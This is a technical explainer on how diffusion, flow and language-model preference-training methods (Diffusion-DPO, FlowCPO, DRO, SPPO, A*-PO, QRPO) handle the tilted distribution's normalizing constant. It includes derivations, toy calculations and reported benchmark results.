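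Moving points around doesn't change the total probability. The Gaussian noise starts with a total probability of one, so the distribution of generated images also has a total of one, however badly the network has learned its velocities. Training doesn't need the data distribution's normalizing constant either, because it uses samples from that distribution. The tilted distribution is different because only weights are available for it.

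A flow model can still get cluster weights wrong. Its ideal velocity has a simple relation to the score function of the noisy data, as Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) set out in *FlowCPO*:

v(x,t) = −[x + t ∇ log q_t(x)] / (1−t)

where q_t is the distribution of x_t. An error in one is therefore an error in the other. But it is an ordinary learning error, and the objective itself has the right target.

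### Contrastive Flow Matching changes the target

Stoica, Ramanujan and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Flow Matching*, deliberately change that target. When a model generates images of a given class, such as a breed of dog, flow matching often gives results that look like an average of several possible images. Their loss also pushes the predicted velocity away from that of an unrelated training example:

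L = E[ ‖v(x_t, t, y) − u‖² − λ ‖v(x_t, t, y) − ũ‖² ]

Here y is the class and ũ = ε̃ − x̃₀ comes from another image and noise sample in the batch. (Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to contrastive balance.)

The minimizer takes only a few lines. Fix x_t, t and y, and expand the squares. Apart from terms that don't contain v, the expected loss is

(1−λ) ‖v‖² − 2 v · ( E[u | x_t, y] − λ E[ũ] )

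The unrelated example is independent of x_t, so its average velocity is the same everywhere. Call it T. For λ below 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

v = ( E[u | x_t, y] − λT ) / (1−λ)

Ordinary flow matching would give the velocity E[u | x_t, y], which carries noise exactly to the distribution of images of class y. The new velocities carry noise to a different distribution, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

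A one-dimensional case shows where. Suppose class y is a bell curve with mean m_y and width s, and the noise has a width of 1. The variance of x_t is V = (1−t)²s² + t², and the correct velocity is

−m_y + (V′/2V) (x − (1−t) m_y)

where V′ is the derivative of V with respect to t. If two points are a distance d apart, d changes at the rate (V′/2V)d, so it stays proportional to √V. It therefore shrinks from 1 to s on the way from noise to data, as it should. The contrastive loss divides this rate by 1−λ, and the term in T affects both points equally, so the final width is

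s^(1/(1−λ))

Classes narrower than the noise come out too narrow, and wider ones come out too wide. Solving the same equation for the average point shows that each class mean also moves away from the overall mean m, by a positive multiple of m_y − m. For two equally common classes with means of ±2 and widths of 0.5:

| λ | Width | Class means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | ±2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.482 | ±2.09 |
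| 0.15 | 0.442 | ±2.30 |

At λ = 0.05, the value Stoica and colleagues use, the change is small here, but it is proportionally larger in directions where the data vary less. For example, a width of 0.01 would shrink by 22%.

The table shows results for models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Recall estimates how much of the variety of real images the model covers. REPA is a training aid that uses features from another vision model.

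| Model | FID | FID, contrastive | Recall | Recall, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B/2 | 42.28 | 33.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 20.01 | 16.32 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SiT-B/2 with REPA | 27.33 | 20.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 11.14 | 7.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

FID improved a lot and recall barely moved, dropping by 0.01 for both REPA models. Training toward the wrong distribution probably brought the images closer to the real ones because the baseline models already fit the data imperfectly, producing blurry or ambiguous images between classes, and the contrastive term partly offsets that error. Stoica and colleagues remark that departing from perfect distribution modeling might produce better images.

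The gain is sensitive to λ. For the largest REPA model, FID was 7.29 at λ = 0.05, 9.86 at 0.1 and 19.21 at 0.15, which is much worse than with no contrastive term. The gain also overlaps with that from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's prediction for a class and its prediction with no class specified. With guidance tuned for each model, FID was 1.97 with the contrastive loss and 2.09 without it.

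Anyone who knows T can in principle reverse the distortion by computing the ordinary velocity as (1−λ)v + λT. Stoica and colleagues use this correction when they combine their model with guidance.

### Diffusion-DPO cancels Z and approximates the rest

Preference training reintroduces a target with an unknown normalizing constant. Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to two images generated from the same prompt, and log Z cancels as it does for text. But DPO also needs the probability of each output. A language model can compute this exactly for text, but a diffusion model can't do so for an image, because the image could have come from any of a vast number of noisy paths and its probability is an integral over all of them.

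Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) explain in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* how the method gets around this. The method compares whole paths instead of finished images and splits the log-probability of a path into a sum over steps. It then applies the logistic loss to each step and averages the results. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality makes this average an upper bound on the loss for the whole path.

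The bound can be loose. If the reward gap, rescaled for the number of steps, is 4 at one step and −2 at another, the average gap is 1. The loss computed from that average is 0.31, but the average of the two separate losses is 1.07. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes a further approximation. The paths should be sampled from the model's own distribution over paths that end in each image, but this is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO just adds noise to the image.

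For one step, the log-probability ratio becomes a difference in squared error. Write Δ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t)‖², the amount by which the model predicts the noise in image x worse than the reference does. With the step weights absorbed into a constant k, the loss for a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l is

L = −log σ( −k [ Δ(x_w) − Δ(x_l) ] )

Even with perfect comparisons of every pair of images, the minimum of this loss is not guaranteed to be the tilted distribution. Z cancels exactly, but the remaining terms are only proxies for log-probabilities.

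### Both errors can grow

Adding the same amount to both errors leaves the loss unchanged, which is another form of likelihood underdetermination. Both errors can therefore rise without increasing the loss, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise while the margin between them widened, and the generated images got worse. *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports a similar drift in video generation, where the model eventually collapsed.

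The cause is easiest to see at full noise. There, the preferred and rejected images have both turned into the same noise sample, so a flow model has to predict one velocity v for both. Suppose the correct velocities are 1 for the preferred image and −1 for the rejected one. The difference in squared error is (v − 1)² − (v + 1)², or −4v:

| v | Error, preferred | Error, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
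| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| 10 | 81 | 121 | −40 |

The ideal prediction for the preferred image is v = 1, but the difference keeps improving as v grows. Han and colleagues prove more generally that this signed loss, a simplified version of the FlowDPO loss, can be unbounded below. The full FlowDPO loss puts the difference inside a logistic function, so it can't fall below zero, but in this example no finite v minimizes it. Contrastive Flow Matching avoids the problem by keeping λ below 1. With λ = 0.05, the minimum here would be at v = 1.105.

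Squared errors also extend the damage to parts of an image that have no defect. *DenseDPO* (2025) blurred the central patches of 5,195 real photographs and compared the model's errors on the blurred and original versions. The blurred versions had higher errors even outside the blurred patches. Training a model to avoid blur by raising its error on the blurred version would therefore also make it worse at the intact regions.

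Fu and colleagues shrink the rejected image's gradient whenever it would raise the error on the preferred image. The same condition governs displacement in language models. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) instead adds a penalty that applies when a video model does worse than its reference on the preferred clip.

Variety can suffer as well. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, then labeled four clusters good and four bad and applied Diffusion-DPO. The result deviated from the ideal distribution, and with prolonged training the model collapsed onto too few clusters. They suggest training only briefly and then amplifying the change during generation:

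∇ log π_ref + w (∇ log π_DPO − ∇ log π_ref)

If π_DPO were the exact tilted distribution, this would be the score function of a tilted distribution with β/w in place of β, and the new normalizing constant would again drop out. The match is only approximate for noisy images. Jiang and colleagues report higher rewards, lower FID and more variety than with Diffusion-DPO.

### FlowCPO adds the errors instead of subtracting them

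FlowCPO, which Han and colleagues introduced in September 2026, fits the preferred and rejected images separately. It defines a distribution π⁺ of good images, proportional to π_ref(y|x) σ(2ωr(x,y)), and a distribution π⁻ of bad ones with −r in place of r. The constant ω sets how sharply the two differ. The reward is then

r(x,y) = (1/2ω) [ log( π⁺(y|x)/π⁻(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt ]

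The last term plays the same role as β log Z(x), and training doesn't require it because the method learns from samples of both distributions. But the target differs from DPO's. For A, B and C, with 2ω = 1, π⁺ is 0.518, 0.233 and 0.249, while the tilted distribution is 0.476, 0.143 and 0.381.

Let v_old be a moving average of recent versions of the model. FlowCPO builds two velocities from it,

v⁺ = (1−β) v_old + β v_θ and v⁻ = (1+β) v_old − β v_θ

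and minimizes the squared error of v⁺ on preferred images plus λ times that of v⁻ on rejected ones. (This β is a mixing weight, not the price of departing from the reference.) Under smoothness conditions, Han and colleagues prove that the loss, plus a constant, is an upper bound on KL(π⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺) + λ KL(π⁻ ‖ π_θ⁻), where π_θ⁺ and π_θ⁻ are the distributions that v⁺ and v⁻ generate.

When λ is positive, both errors now have a plus sign, so the loss can't fall below zero. Han and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee stable training, and the full-noise example supports them. With λ = 1, the loss in that example is smallest at v_θ = v_old + 1/β for any v_old. As the moving average v_old moves toward v_θ, this minimum shifts with it, so the model can still drift.

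The deployed model uses v_θ, which equals v⁺ only when β = 1. If both velocities fit their targets perfectly at the default β of 0.5, then v_θ = 1.5v⁺ − 0.5v⁻, so the deployed model overshoots π⁺. This equation has the same form as Contrastive Flow Matching's minimizer with λ = 1/3, except that it moves away from the rejected images instead of the average image.

Han and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, they generated 16 images with the original model and paired the ones that scored best and worst on an automatic measure. They trained separate models for three goals: composing the objects a prompt asks for (GenEval), rendering text legibly (OCR) and general appeal (measured here by ImageReward). The table gives scores at a guidance strength of 3.

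| Method | GenEval | OCR | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.25 |

The advantage was less consistent when the pairs came from other image generators. FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but training on preferred images alone did better on several measures of general appeal.

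The FlowDPO model trained for general appeal shows the clearest sign of lost quality. Its GenEval score fell from 0.59 to 0.39, even though its PickScore, one of the measures used to choose its training pairs, rose. The corresponding GenEval scores were 0.65 for FlowCPO and 0.69 for training on preferred images only.

Another test made λ negative, so that training subtracted the rejected images' error. All the models in this test trained on GenEval pairs. A weight of −0.1 gave a GenEval score of 0.77, better than the 0.72 from preferred images only. A weight of −1 gave 0.70 and lowered ImageReward from 1.03 to −0.28. As in Contrastive Flow Matching, subtraction helped when the weight was small and did harm when it was large. But a weight of 10 or −10 made training diverge, so subtraction isn't the only source of instability.

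Han and colleagues also measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images among eight generated from the same prompt.

| Method | GenEval model, guidance 1 | GenEval model, guidance 4.5 | General-appeal model, guidance 1 | General-appeal model, guidance 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.16 | 1.65 | 2.28 | 1.77 |
| Preferred images only | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
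| FlowDPO | 1.89 | 1.56 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| FlowCPO | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.53 |

Every method reduced variety in these tests. Training only on preferred images cancels no constant and subtracts no error, yet it reduced variety about as much as the other methods. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from concentrating on preferred images, which any preference method is meant to do to some extent. Raising guidance from 1 to 4.5 on the original model had a larger effect than any of the training methods, cutting the variety score from 2.16 to 1.65 on the GenEval prompts.

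## Can the constant be put back, and at what cost?

A method that trains on one response at a time has nothing to subtract. A user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up hasn't compared it with another answer, and a program that runs unit tests scores one piece of code at a time. Richemond and colleagues argue that single ratings like these are far more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper to collect. To use them, rearrange the equation from which DPO was derived:

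r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Put the policy in training in place of π*, and square the difference between the two sides:

L = [ r(x,y) − V(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

Here V(x) is the value the method uses for β log Z(x). If V(x) is right, this loss removes the freedom that DPO leaves. In the toy case with β = 1, V is 0.742, so one training example of A, with reward 0.693, sets A's probability at 0.476 even if C never appears. Unlike a penalty on the pair's total probability, V contains information about C, so the result depends on how the method obtains V.

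### Learning it

Direct reward optimization (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network to predict V(x) from the prompt, much as FlowRL does. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is trajectory balance with V(x)/β as the learned log Z. DRO's guarantee likewise requires training responses that cover everything the reference policy can produce.

Real data are far from meeting that condition. If a prompt has only one rated response, setting V(x) equal to its reward and leaving the policy unchanged brings the loss to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rating. The method works only because the value network shares parameters across prompts, which makes it hard to fit each reward exactly.

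Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong V. If μ is the distribution of the training responses and π_V is the policy that minimizes the loss for a fixed V, then

|log( π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) )| ≤ (2/β) max_y |( V̄(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) )|

where V̄(x) is the best V for the policy π_V. In the toy case with reference samples and V fixed at 0, the bound is 0.65 and the largest actual error is 0.31. The bound is zero when μ equals π_V, which fits the earlier result that a wrong constant does no harm on average when the samples are fresh.

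They tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5, an older family of language models, and used another language model as the judge. They compared it with KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that assumes the same constant for every prompt in a batch. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. Part of that lead may come from the labels, because DRO used the numerical ratings while KTO used only whether each rating was above or below the batch average.

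A second test bears more directly on the constant. In shorter runs, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. This fell to 72.1% when the researchers used a single value for the whole batch, so letting the constant vary added a few points. When the policy and the value function shared one network, the win rate was only 55.5%. Learning the constant therefore requires a second large network, trained alongside the first.

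### Guessing it

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid the second network by replacing log Z(x) with a fixed number. Their method, SPPO, works in rounds. A response's reward is its chance of beating a random response from the current policy π_t, and the target for the next round is proportional to π_t(y|x) exp(η × win rate), where η plays the role of 1/β. The fixed number is η/2 for every prompt.

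Wu and colleagues make an odd assumption to justify the constant. They suppose that one response in any pair is sure to win, and that each is equally likely to be the winner. Every response then wins half its comparisons in the long run, which makes log Z equal to η/2, but it also means all responses are equally good and there is nothing to learn. They acknowledge that the right constant depends on how people's preferences behave.

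Guessing η/2 for log Z never overestimates it, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. For A, B and C, with win rates of 0.517, 0.357 and 0.673 against the reference policy, log Z is 0.506 at η = 1, where the guess is 0.5, and 5.58 at η = 10, where the guess is 5. If the better response always wins and there are many responses of different quality, log Z at η = 10 is 7.70, and using the guess of 5 makes the target probabilities add up to about 15 instead of 1.

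SPPO draws new responses at the start of each round, which limits the harm. Its loss for one labeled pair pulls the implicit reward of the preferred response toward ½ and that of the rejected one toward −½, exactly as the two extra terms in Cal-DPO do. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores of two models by more than 11 points, to 28.5% for Mistral-7B and 38.8% for Llama-3-8B. They also report that it outperformed repeated rounds of DPO and IPO on several benchmarks. But SPPO estimates win rates from more than two responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

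### Why a sample average can fail

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so one could estimate it by sampling some responses and averaging exp(r/β) over them. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z(x) depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards.

A sum over 10¹⁸⁸ texts has become an average over a single number, and yet that average can still be hopeless to estimate. Suppose the rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then exp(r/β) has mean exp(1/(2β²)) and variance exp(1/β²)(exp(1/β²) − 1). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the relative variance of one sample:

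exp(1/β²) − 1

This is 1.7 at β = 1, 54 at β = 0.5 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.1. Averaging n samples divides it by n. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that β = 0.1 requires about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. Their formula gives a figure a few thousand times larger, but drawing that many samples is impossible in either case.

A rough estimate of Z would need fewer samples than the relative variance implies, but still far too many. At β = 0.1, nearly all of Z comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, a response that good appears about once in 10²³ draws.

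With a realistic sample size, the main problem is that the estimate is too low. The true value of β log Z is 5, but ten samples give an estimate that averages about 1.3 and varies by about 0.6, and a thousand samples give an average of about 2.6. Someone who repeated the ten-sample estimate might trust it because the answers would be fairly similar. At β = 0.1, underestimating V by 3.7, the average error with ten samples, raises the target for every response's log-probability by 37.

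The relative variance depends on the spread of the rewards relative to β. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and β is also 0.1, the relative variance is only 1.7. Real rewards also have a maximum, unlike a bell curve, so the example is extreme, but any reward distribution with a long upper tail has some version of the problem.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can make the rare high-reward responses more common by drawing from another distribution q and giving each response the weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / q(y|x), whose average is Z(x). Distributional policy gradients use these weights. They train the policy to minimize KL(π* ‖ π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, and follow the gradient

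−(1/Z(x)) E_q[ ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / q(y|x) ) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

For a single prompt, an error in Z(x) changes only the size of the step, because Z(x) scales the whole expression. With many prompts, it also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If the estimate for one prompt is ten times too low, that prompt contributes ten times too much to the update of the shared parameters.

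The best q is the tilted distribution, for which every sample gives exactly Z. A policy close to the target therefore estimates the constant well, but if a policy has missed something important, its samples may not show it. Suppose the current policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest between A and B in the usual ratio of 10 to 3. A batch of 100 samples contains no C 90% of the time, and then the estimate of Z is 1.3 instead of 2.1. The remaining batches give 9.3 or more. The estimates average 2.1, but no single batch gives a value close to that. Richemond and colleagues chose a method that trains on fixed data partly to avoid the high variance of importance weights.

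### Right-or-wrong rewards are easier

In math and coding, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability p, the average has only two terms:

β log Z(x) = β ln( 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1) )

At p = 0.25 and β = 0.5, this is 0.477. The only unknown is p, which a modest number of samples can estimate. The relative variance of one sample can't exceed (1 − p)/p, however small β is. For p = 0.25 that limit is 3, compared with 10⁴³ for the bell curve.

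*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called A*-PO. First, the reference model answers each training question N = 8 times, and the average of exp(r/β) gives V(x). Then, with V(x) held fixed, the policy answers each question once per update and learns from the squared loss at the start of this section. The method needs no value network and no group of responses to compare.

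In the method's guarantee, the error from estimating V grows with the smaller of e^(1/β) − 1 and 1/p_min, where p_min is the reference model's lowest success rate on any question. The method can therefore tolerate a tiny β as long as the reference model solves each question at least some of the time. But the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, N, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

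### Two values of β

In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues depart from the theory in one respect, by estimating V with β₁ = 0.5 but training with β₂ = 0.001. The larger value smooths the estimate. If the true success rate is 1%, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The error is small at β = 0.5, where the correct value is 0.031, but large at β = 0.001, where the correct value is 0.995.

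The drawback is that V no longer matches the loss. For p = 0.25, V is 0.477, but the constant for β₂ = 0.001 is 0.999. With the mismatched value, the equation requires correct answers to be e⁵²³ times as likely as under the reference policy. No policy can achieve that, so the loss can't reach zero, and on a fixed dataset the result would depend on which responses the data contains.

The method works with fresh samples because V then adds nothing to the average gradient, and β₁ only sets a baseline. This cancellation is exact for the first gradient step on each batch and approximate for later steps. The target is the tilted distribution for β₂ = 0.001, which answers correctly almost every time if the reference model ever does. Brantley and colleagues' guarantee assumes the same β in both stages, so it doesn't directly cover their experiments, which used different values.

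A large β₁ puts this baseline near the reference model's average score, and a small one puts it near 1 for any question with at least one correct answer among the eight. When the baseline is near 1, correct answers earn no credit, and the model learns only by being pushed away from mistakes. In their tests, accuracy improved as β₁ fell from infinity toward 1/8, but they expect even smaller values to do harm. Accuracy also improved as N rose from 1, leveling off at about 8 samples.

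In the main experiments, Qwen2.5 models were trained on 7,500 competition math problems. The table shows the results at the 7-billion-parameter size. The last column gives the average over four math benchmarks, including MATH500.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory (%) | KL from reference | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 62.8 | 38.9 |
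| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 | 74.4 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 | 73.2 | 49.1 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 | 76.2 | 50.3 |

REBEL is the most informative comparison because it cancels the constant. Its accuracy here was about the same as A*-PO's, and at 3 billion parameters it was ahead on all four benchmarks. Putting the constant back mostly saved time and memory, since the model processes one response at a time instead of two. GRPO drew only two responses per question in these runs, which made its group average very noisy, so it may have been more accurate with a larger group.

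The saving was larger for long answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a limit of 16,384 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. The three methods' average accuracies on four sets of competition problems were within a point of each other. The first stage also identifies questions that the reference model never solves. Skipping those questions cut training time by 28% with no loss of accuracy.

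### Using the group at hand

Training that already draws several responses per prompt can estimate the constant from them. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give each of N responses the weight

wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/τ) / [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/τ) ]

where R is the reward and τ plays the role of β. The denominator is the group's estimate of Z for a target that tilts the policy the responses came from. Each weight therefore estimates how much more likely a response should become.

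Whether the estimate matters depends on which divergence training minimizes. For KL(π_θ ‖ π*), the update uses log wᵢ minus the group's average of log w, which equals (Rᵢ − R̄)/τ, where R̄ is the group's average reward. The estimated constant cancels, leaving the ordinary policy gradient with an average-reward baseline. For KL(π* ‖ π_θ), the update uses wᵢ itself, as in distributional policy gradients, so the estimated constant remains in the update.

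In a group of four answers with one right and τ = 0.5, the estimate of Z is 2.6, and the weights are 2.85 for the right answer and 0.38 for each wrong one. As τ goes to zero, the weights approach 4 and 0, or 1.33 and 0 if three of the four are right. Dividing by Z therefore gives a correct answer more credit when the model rarely solves the question. Zhang and Ba find that the model learns faster with some weightings of this kind than with the standard one. The paper's main reported gains come from two other changes, a reference policy that follows the model and a better estimate of the KL penalty.

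No weight can exceed N, because each response is included in the average used to normalize its weight. In a group of eight, the largest possible weight is eight, even if the true target makes one response a million times as likely. This limit keeps training stable, but only by understating rare successes, as the small sample from the bell curve did.

### Choosing a reward whose constant is known

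Matrenok and colleagues turn the problem around. If the distribution of rewards were known, Z could be calculated exactly, so they replace the reward with one whose distribution is always the same. The new reward is a quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = P( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref

A response that beats 90% of the reference policy's responses gets 0.9. If ties are rare, exactly 10% of the reference policy's responses have quantiles between 0 and 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards looked like, and the average becomes an easy integral:

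Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

The constant no longer depends on the prompt. Ma and Collins's binary objective requires this property, which was not guaranteed there but holds here by construction. With 1/η in place of β, the same constant is also exact for SPPO when the better response always wins, because the win rate is then a quantile.

A response should gain probability only if its quantile is higher than β log Z. At β = 0.1, Z is 2,202 and β log Z is 0.77, so only responses above the reference policy's 77th percentile become more likely. The best responses become about 10 times as likely, and a median response becomes about one-fifteenth as likely. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% gain probability.

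The resulting method, QRPO, uses R_q as the reward and this constant in the squared loss. Sampling error remains because the quantile has to be estimated from reference responses, but it is much milder. With n reference responses, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(q(1−q)/n) for a true quantile q, or 0.095 for q = 0.9 and n = 10. The estimate is also correct on average, unlike the logarithm of an estimated Z. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so at β = 0.1 the target for log(π_θ/π_ref) is either −7.7 or 2.3. For q = 0.9, these targets average 1.3, which is the correct value, but the network has to do the averaging over many similar examples.

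### What quantiles throw away

Quantiles preserve the ranking of the responses to a prompt but not how much better one response is than another. If the best answer is barely better than the worst, QRPO changes the policy as much as it would if one answer were excellent and the rest dangerous.

Quantiles also discard the level of the reward. In the two-prompt example, C and E are the best answers to their prompts, so both have a quantile of 1, although C is much better. The constant is the same for every prompt only because the new reward removes such differences between prompts. QRPO restores the constant that determines the policy's probabilities, but it doesn't provide a score comparable across prompts.

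Ties also make the formula inaccurate. With only A, B and C, the quantiles are 0.8, 0.3 and 1, and Z at β = 1 is 2.06, while the formula gives 1.72. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the frequency of each value and sum over them. This corrects Z, but replacing rewards with quantiles can still shrink the gap between good and bad answers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer has a quantile of 1 and a wrong one has 1 − p, where p is the reference model's chance of answering correctly. If p is 1%, the two differ by 0.01, and at β = 0.1 training should raise the odds of a correct answer by only about 10%. The original reward would raise them by a factor of about 22,000. Quantiles suit the smooth scores of a reward model, for which direct estimates of Z can fail. They do badly when successes are rare, a case where A*-PO's estimate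 works well.

The reference policy also sets the scale, so once a model is far better than its reference, nearly all its responses have quantiles close to 1 and receive almost the same reward. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference and starting again, which compounds the tilt as REBEL's rounds do.

### QRPO in experiments

They trained 225 models with each of four methods, varying the data, learning rate and β, and chose the best using separate validation data. All four methods used the same reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Magpie-Air is a chat dataset whose responses come from a stronger model than either of the two trained here.

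| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO has a clear lead with Llama but little or no lead with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, the Llama model averaged 20.9% before training, 26.1% with REBEL, 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO.

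These results don't show how much the exact constant contributed. QRPO differs from REBEL both in training on single responses and in using quantiles, and testing REBEL with quantile rewards would have separated the two effects. The quantiles were also crude estimates, based on one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. Adding reference responses helped steadily when the training data came from the reference model, but very little when it came from a stronger model.

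Knowing the constant didn't stop preferred responses from becoming less likely either. In the preference data Matrenok and colleagues tracked, preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. Responses above a threshold quantile should become more likely, and those below it less likely. At β = 0.1 the threshold was 0.77, and preferred responses rose in probability while rejected ones fell. At β = 0.01 and below, the threshold is above 0.95, so both groups should fall, and both did. Their best chat model used β = 0.0003. They warn that at such small values, the loss mostly pushes probability away from the training responses and depends on the network to shift it to good ones. Training at small β improved quickly at first and then deteriorated sharply.

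### A check for known rewards

The same equation can test a finished model, however its developers trained it. For several responses to one prompt, compute

v(y) = r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

If the policy is the tilted distribution, v(y) equals β log Z(x) for every response. In the toy case, v is 0.742 for A, B and C. The variance of v is the log-variance loss up to a factor of β², but here it serves as a measurement instead of a training objective.

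The responses have to come from more than one source. The policy that fits the A–B comparisons perfectly but keeps C at 0.2 gives v = 0.486 for both A and B, and 1.386 for C. It would pass a check that used only A and B, because the discrepancy appears only at C. The check should therefore include responses from the policy, the reference and any stronger source available.

If we know the constant, we can check the level as well as the spread. A and B agree on 0.486, but the correct value is 0.742, so we can tell from these two responses alone that their total probability is too high. We can make this check with QRPO's formula or, for right-or-wrong rewards, with a good estimate of p. The average of v over the policy's own responses is J, the average reward minus the KL penalty, so it can't exceed β log Z(x).

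The error implied by a difference in v depends on β. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 between two values of v means the ratio of the two probabilities is off by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The check takes one pass through each model per response. It also works with a reward model trained on comparisons, but then only the spread of v is informative, because the scores may contain an arbitrary shift for each prompt.
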